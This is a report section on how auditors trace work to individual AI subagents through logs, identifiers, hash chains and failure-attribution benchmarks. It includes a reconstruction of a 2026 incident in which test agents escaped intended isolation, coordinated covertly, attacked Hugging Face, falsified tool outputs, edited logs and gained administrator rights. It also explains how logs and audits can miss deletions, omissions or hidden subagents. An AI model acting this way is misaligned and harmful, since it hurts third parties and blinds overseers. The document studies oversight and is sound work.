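Wang, Zhao and colleagues' tool-choice test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in a set of 36, and found no difference when they compared each model with itself. That is the right result for a test of model identity, but it means the test can identify the model and not the agent that did the work. An isotope test similarly cannot distinguish two bales from the same field, though the bale numbers used in the United States can.

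In practice, subagents often have different instructions, which may make their outputs differ. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the models behind coding agents from how the agents checked their work, recovered from failures and handled conflicting requirements. They picked the correct model out of 24 in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, but needed separate reference data for each of three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions). When the test included models missing from the reference data, accuracy averaged over known and unknown models fell to about 80 per cent.

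An auditor might therefore be able to tell a subagent that searched the literature from one that checked calculations, even if both ran the same model. But the difference would come from their instructions and tools, which the orchestrator could give to any copy of the model. The orchestrator could also do the work itself under the same instructions and attribute the result to a subagent.

A watermark could distinguish identical copies if the operator gave each subagent its own key, just as each gin could have its own DNA marker. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe a scheme, AGENTWM, that biases an agent's choice of actions differently for each user, although its purpose is to prove ownership of the agent. The watermark would identify only the key, so the auditor would also need a reliable record of which subagent had used it.

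Researchers also rely on records to work out which of several agents caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which tests methods for this, defines the task as finding the responsible agent and step from the trace of the run.

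## Logs and identifiers that show which AI subagent did the work

Two copies of one model can return identical answers, but the software that starts them can give each copy its own number and log what that copy did. If the log is accurate and includes the right details, readers can use it to tell apart subagents whose text is indistinguishable.

### What a run log must hold

A run is one execution of an agent, from when software starts it to when it stops. To trace a result to the subagent that produced it, an auditor needs at least six things for each run.

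| Field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which copy acted, even if several shared a name and a model |
| Parent run | Which agent delegated the work |
| Model version | Which model the platform loaded |
| Instructions and inputs | The task and the material that the subagent received |
| Tool calls, with times | What the subagent searched, ran or changed |
| Hash of the output | Whether a given text is the one the subagent returned |

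The hash is the same kind of short code that protects entries on a blockchain. An auditor can calculate the hash of a passage in the final report and search the log for it. A match shows which run returned exactly that text. But changing one comma changes the hash, and an orchestrator may rewrite what its subagents return, so the log should also keep the texts. The auditor can then follow a passage through later edits.

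A log can easily omit which agent started a task. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent A that hands a task to an agent B, which uses an add-on program to call an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. The paper proposes a measure called attribution completeness, the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility. If a run contains 200 actions and the auditor can trace 150 of them back to the user's request, attribution completeness is 75 per cent.

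*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would record the full chain from the user down for every tool call. It would also list the agent that chose the action and the agent that carried it out, because these can differ. The record includes the authority behind the call, which is the overlap of all the permissions along the chain. If the user allows reading and writing files but the orchestrator passes on only permission to read, the subagent may only read:

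{read, write} ∩ {read} = {read}

*SARC* warns that a workflow that condenses all this into "the agent decided X" loses the information about who decided. An orchestrator's final report can easily lose it too.

### Signatures, hash chains and missing entries

Operators can keep a log in a form that reveals later changes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, numbers its log entries and links them with hashes, as a blockchain does. Editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain, and deleting one also leaves a gap in the numbering.

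But someone with full control of the database can rewrite every entry and recalculate every hash, and the chain will look intact. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a valid chain.

The operator can expose such changes by regularly depositing the latest hash somewhere it cannot alter, such as a public log. A rewritten chain will then fail to match the deposited hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a similar system for agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency already uses public, append-only logs across the internet to record the certificates that identify websites.

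A digital signature shows who vouched for an entry. The platform signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. However, anyone who steals the secret key can sign entries too.

As on the cotton platforms, neither technique catches an entry that was false from the start. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people who rely on an append-only log still have to trust whoever runs it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves a related point about omissions. Suppose two runs have the same log, but the agent in one of them also did something that the log leaves out. Every signature and hash is valid in both cases, so an auditor cannot use them to tell which case is real.

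The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent harness's log of its own activity flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. With so few planted errors, the outside log's true detection rate could be as low as about 88 per cent, but the difference between the two logs is far too large to be due to chance. An outside log still covers only the activity that passes through it.

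These logs can also contain confidential material. *aiAuthZ* handles this by erasing the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes and the recorded decisions. An auditor could still match an exact copy of a subagent's text to its hash, but could no longer trace a passage the orchestrator had edited.

### Identifiers and delegated authority

A run number is useful on the platform that issued it, but a website or another company's agent needs an identifier that it can read and check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving IDs to individual instances of AI systems, such as one chat session, much as a registration identifies one particular Boeing 747. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an "agent card" with further information, and says a unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

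*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes how an agent could split a harmful task among several subagents, and how an ID could link their activities to the original agent. The paper also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action. The user would create a digital authorisation for the agent, and the service would check it. People already do something similar when they let a calendar application read their appointments.

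Such an authorisation proves that an agent was entitled to act, but not that it did the work. If subagent B lends its credentials to another agent, that agent's requests will appear to the service to come from B. *Auditable Agents* draws the same distinction and describes tracing who caused an outcome across several delegations as a largely open problem.

### What agent products disclose

Current products give outsiders only part of the information they would need. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed action traces and the model's visible reasoning, while six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many enterprise products, public documents did not make clear whether anyone could monitor an individual run. Twelve of the 30 had no usage monitoring or only warned users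 who had reached a limit, so their customers would struggle to check how much computing each task had used.

Products also differed in whether they identified themselves to outsiders. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six explicitly presented their traffic as that of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. A website can use the signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not to tell which subagent sent it.

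Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some products may keep fuller logs than their developers disclose. Companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The published findings also don't include a count of how many products give each subagent its own identifier or record which agent delegated to it.

### Finding the agent behind a failure

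Several groups have tested whether a model can read a log and identify which agent's recorded action caused a failure. Their logs already name the agent that acted at each step, so the experiments do not test whether a log is accurate.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these through discussion.

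The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and the step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results across automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
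|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for identifying the agent scored 53.5 per cent. A different method was best at identifying the step, but its score of 14.2 per cent was only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o did worse than chance at finding the step when it was given the whole log at once.

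Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent may act many times in one run. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. The step is especially hard to find in long logs. In the group with the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

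The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In the logs from the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it would not justify blaming that agent for a particular failure.

Later studies have reported higher accuracy on the same dataset, but the models are still unreliable. In *AgenTracer* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1 named the right agent in about two thirds of failures in the automatically generated systems and found the right step in about 30 per cent. In the hand-built system, it named the right agent in just over half of failures and found the right step in only 7 to 13 per cent. *DoVer* (2025) improved the prompts, but GPT-5 still found the right step only around 20 per cent of the time.

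In October, *DeFA* (2026) reported that three models using the step-by-step method named the correct agent in 41 to 47 per cent of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent. Around 60 per cent of their answers were within three steps of the correct step, which could save a human investigator a lot of reading. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many answers for the hand-built system were more than 30 steps away. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), also from October, found that step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compared.

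Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, because a log with several attempts at a task can have more than one plausible decisive step. For this reason, *DoVer* rechecked the labels, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides a test set that includes several experts' views and reasons.

Another solution is to insert errors deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew which agent and step were responsible. This is similar to sending a laboratory cloth of known origin to test its accuracy. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

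*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) instead builds traceable signals into the text as the agents write it, for cases in which no log is available. Like a separate watermark key for each subagent, the method has to be in place before the work starts. If the platform has kept a complete log, an auditor can look up which subagent did the work and does not need any of these methods.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

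The fullest public attempt to reconstruct agents' work from logs concerns an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Many found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they investigated the incident for METR, which tests AI systems, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits, and worked mainly with two sets of records:

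- A copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Many were fragments of files, and once the investigators had pieced these together, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent.

They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board, which fits the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for the board's address. To count the attackers, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read every transcript and mark entries in which the agent attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack. This gave a count of about 700 attackers.

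The figure depends on how the model classified the agents, but moderate errors would not change it much. If the model had missed 10 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other agents, the true number would be about 725. These errors largely cancel out because attackers made up more than half of the group. False positives distort the count much more when only a small share is guilty, as in most of the cotton surveys.

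The investigators also checked whether they had the right transcripts by searching for the action that had written each of 100 random messages from the board. They found the exact action for 93, a probable author for six more, and no author for one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Some transcripts had gaps, so the recorded actions covered a little over 90 per cent.

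OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. An earlier version of this check showed that they contained only around 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack, and OpenAI then supplied the larger set. Without a second record to compare the transcripts with, the investigators could not have known how much was missing. An auditor could probably test a cotton platform in the same way, by picking shipments from customs records and looking for them on the platform, but this is an inference from the agent case.

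Working out which agent had delegated to which was harder. The agents had chosen their own names, and one called PHASEONE10841 passed its work to another whose name also began with PHASEONE. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project. The second agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the second agent. A run log with a parent field might not have recorded these handovers, because the agents arranged them on a board that OpenAI had not meant to exist.

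The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could make a reply appear to come before the request.

At least 96 transcripts, or over 7 per cent, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. Agents also edited log files within their reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate system had recorded. This supports keeping logs outside an agent's control, though even a separately recorded transcript can contain false information.

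The investigators could not rule out deletions, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board. They also could not rule out that other models had played a small part, and they did not know why many agents had stopped at the same time on July 12. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or events outside the period from June 26 to July 13.

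The investigators also largely had to trust their own analysts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

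Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong questioned how independent the investigation was. One objected that OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. The investigators disclosed the redactions and their concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. But METR's team did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

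The criticism is fair about the scope, and OpenAI controlled which records the team saw. But the random sample of messages gave the investigators evidence that the records were complete, and this evidence did not rest only on OpenAI's word. The sample is the strongest part of the reconstruction, although both sets of records came from OpenAI.

### A fourth agent missing from the list

Suppose an orchestrator reports that it used three subagents. A searched the literature, B checked the calculations and C wrote the summary. In fact, B passed the calculations to a fourth agent, D, and returned D's answer as its own. The table shows what four checks would reveal if D ran on the same platform as the others, and if B reached it through an outside service with a separate account. (The case and its figures are invented.)

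| Check | D on the same platform | D on an outside account |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's declared list | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Agents' own reports | D only if B mentions it | D only if B mentions it |
| Platform's log | D, with B as its parent | At most, B's call to an outside service |
| Reconciliation of computing use | 300,000 tokens unaccounted for | No gap, but B's use looks low |

The declared list is wrong, but the orchestrator may have written it in good faith, because it received the calculations from B and may have had no information about D. The list still gives the auditor a specific claim to test.

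Asking the agents adds little. A and C had no contact with D, and B may describe the calculations as its own work. D could give the most useful answer, but the auditor does not yet know that it exists. Matching accounts from A, B and C would be weak evidence that only three agents took part, especially if all three were repeating what the orchestrator had told them.

If the platform's log is complete, it can show which agent did the work. It would contain a run for D with B as its parent. If the outputs of B and D had the same hash, B must have returned D's text unchanged. If B had edited the text, the hashes would differ and the auditor would have to compare the two versions. If the log lacked the parent field, the auditor would know that D had run but not which agent had used it.

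Reconciliation compares the log or the list with the model provider's bill. Providers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. If *T* is the total on the bill and *u* is the recorded use of each declared agent, the unexplained use is

*U* = *T* − Σ*u*

Suppose the bill shows 1,100,000 tokens. The orchestrator used 130,000, A 400,000, B 20,000 and C 250,000, a total of 800,000, so 300,000 are unexplained. Something else used the account. It could be a fourth subagent, D, a failed run that the platform repeated, or another user's work. If ordinary discrepancies reach 5 per cent of the bill, or 55,000 tokens, a D that used fewer tokens than that would go unnoticed.

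If D ran on another account, its tokens would not appear on this bill. The auditor might still wonder how B checked long calculations with only 20,000 tokens. But B could hide that clue by generating unneeded text, much as a mill can pass a volume check by swapping one cotton for another.

One authentic log entry for a fourth subagent would disprove the claim that only three did the work. Confirming the claim is much harder. By the reasoning in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the auditor would need independent records that would have shown a fourth subagent if there had been one. A signed log from the orchestrator's own operator would not be enough, but a log of every call to a model or outside service, kept by someone else, could be.

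The parallels with cotton are an inference, because none of these studies tested them. The declared list resembles a brand's factory list, and D resembles an undeclared subcontractor. The auditor's job is easier than in cotton when a platform starts every subagent, because it can record each start automatically, whereas a gin has to enter its purchases itself. But D is harder to inspect than a workshop, because it may exist for only a few minutes and an inspector can't visit it after it has stopped.
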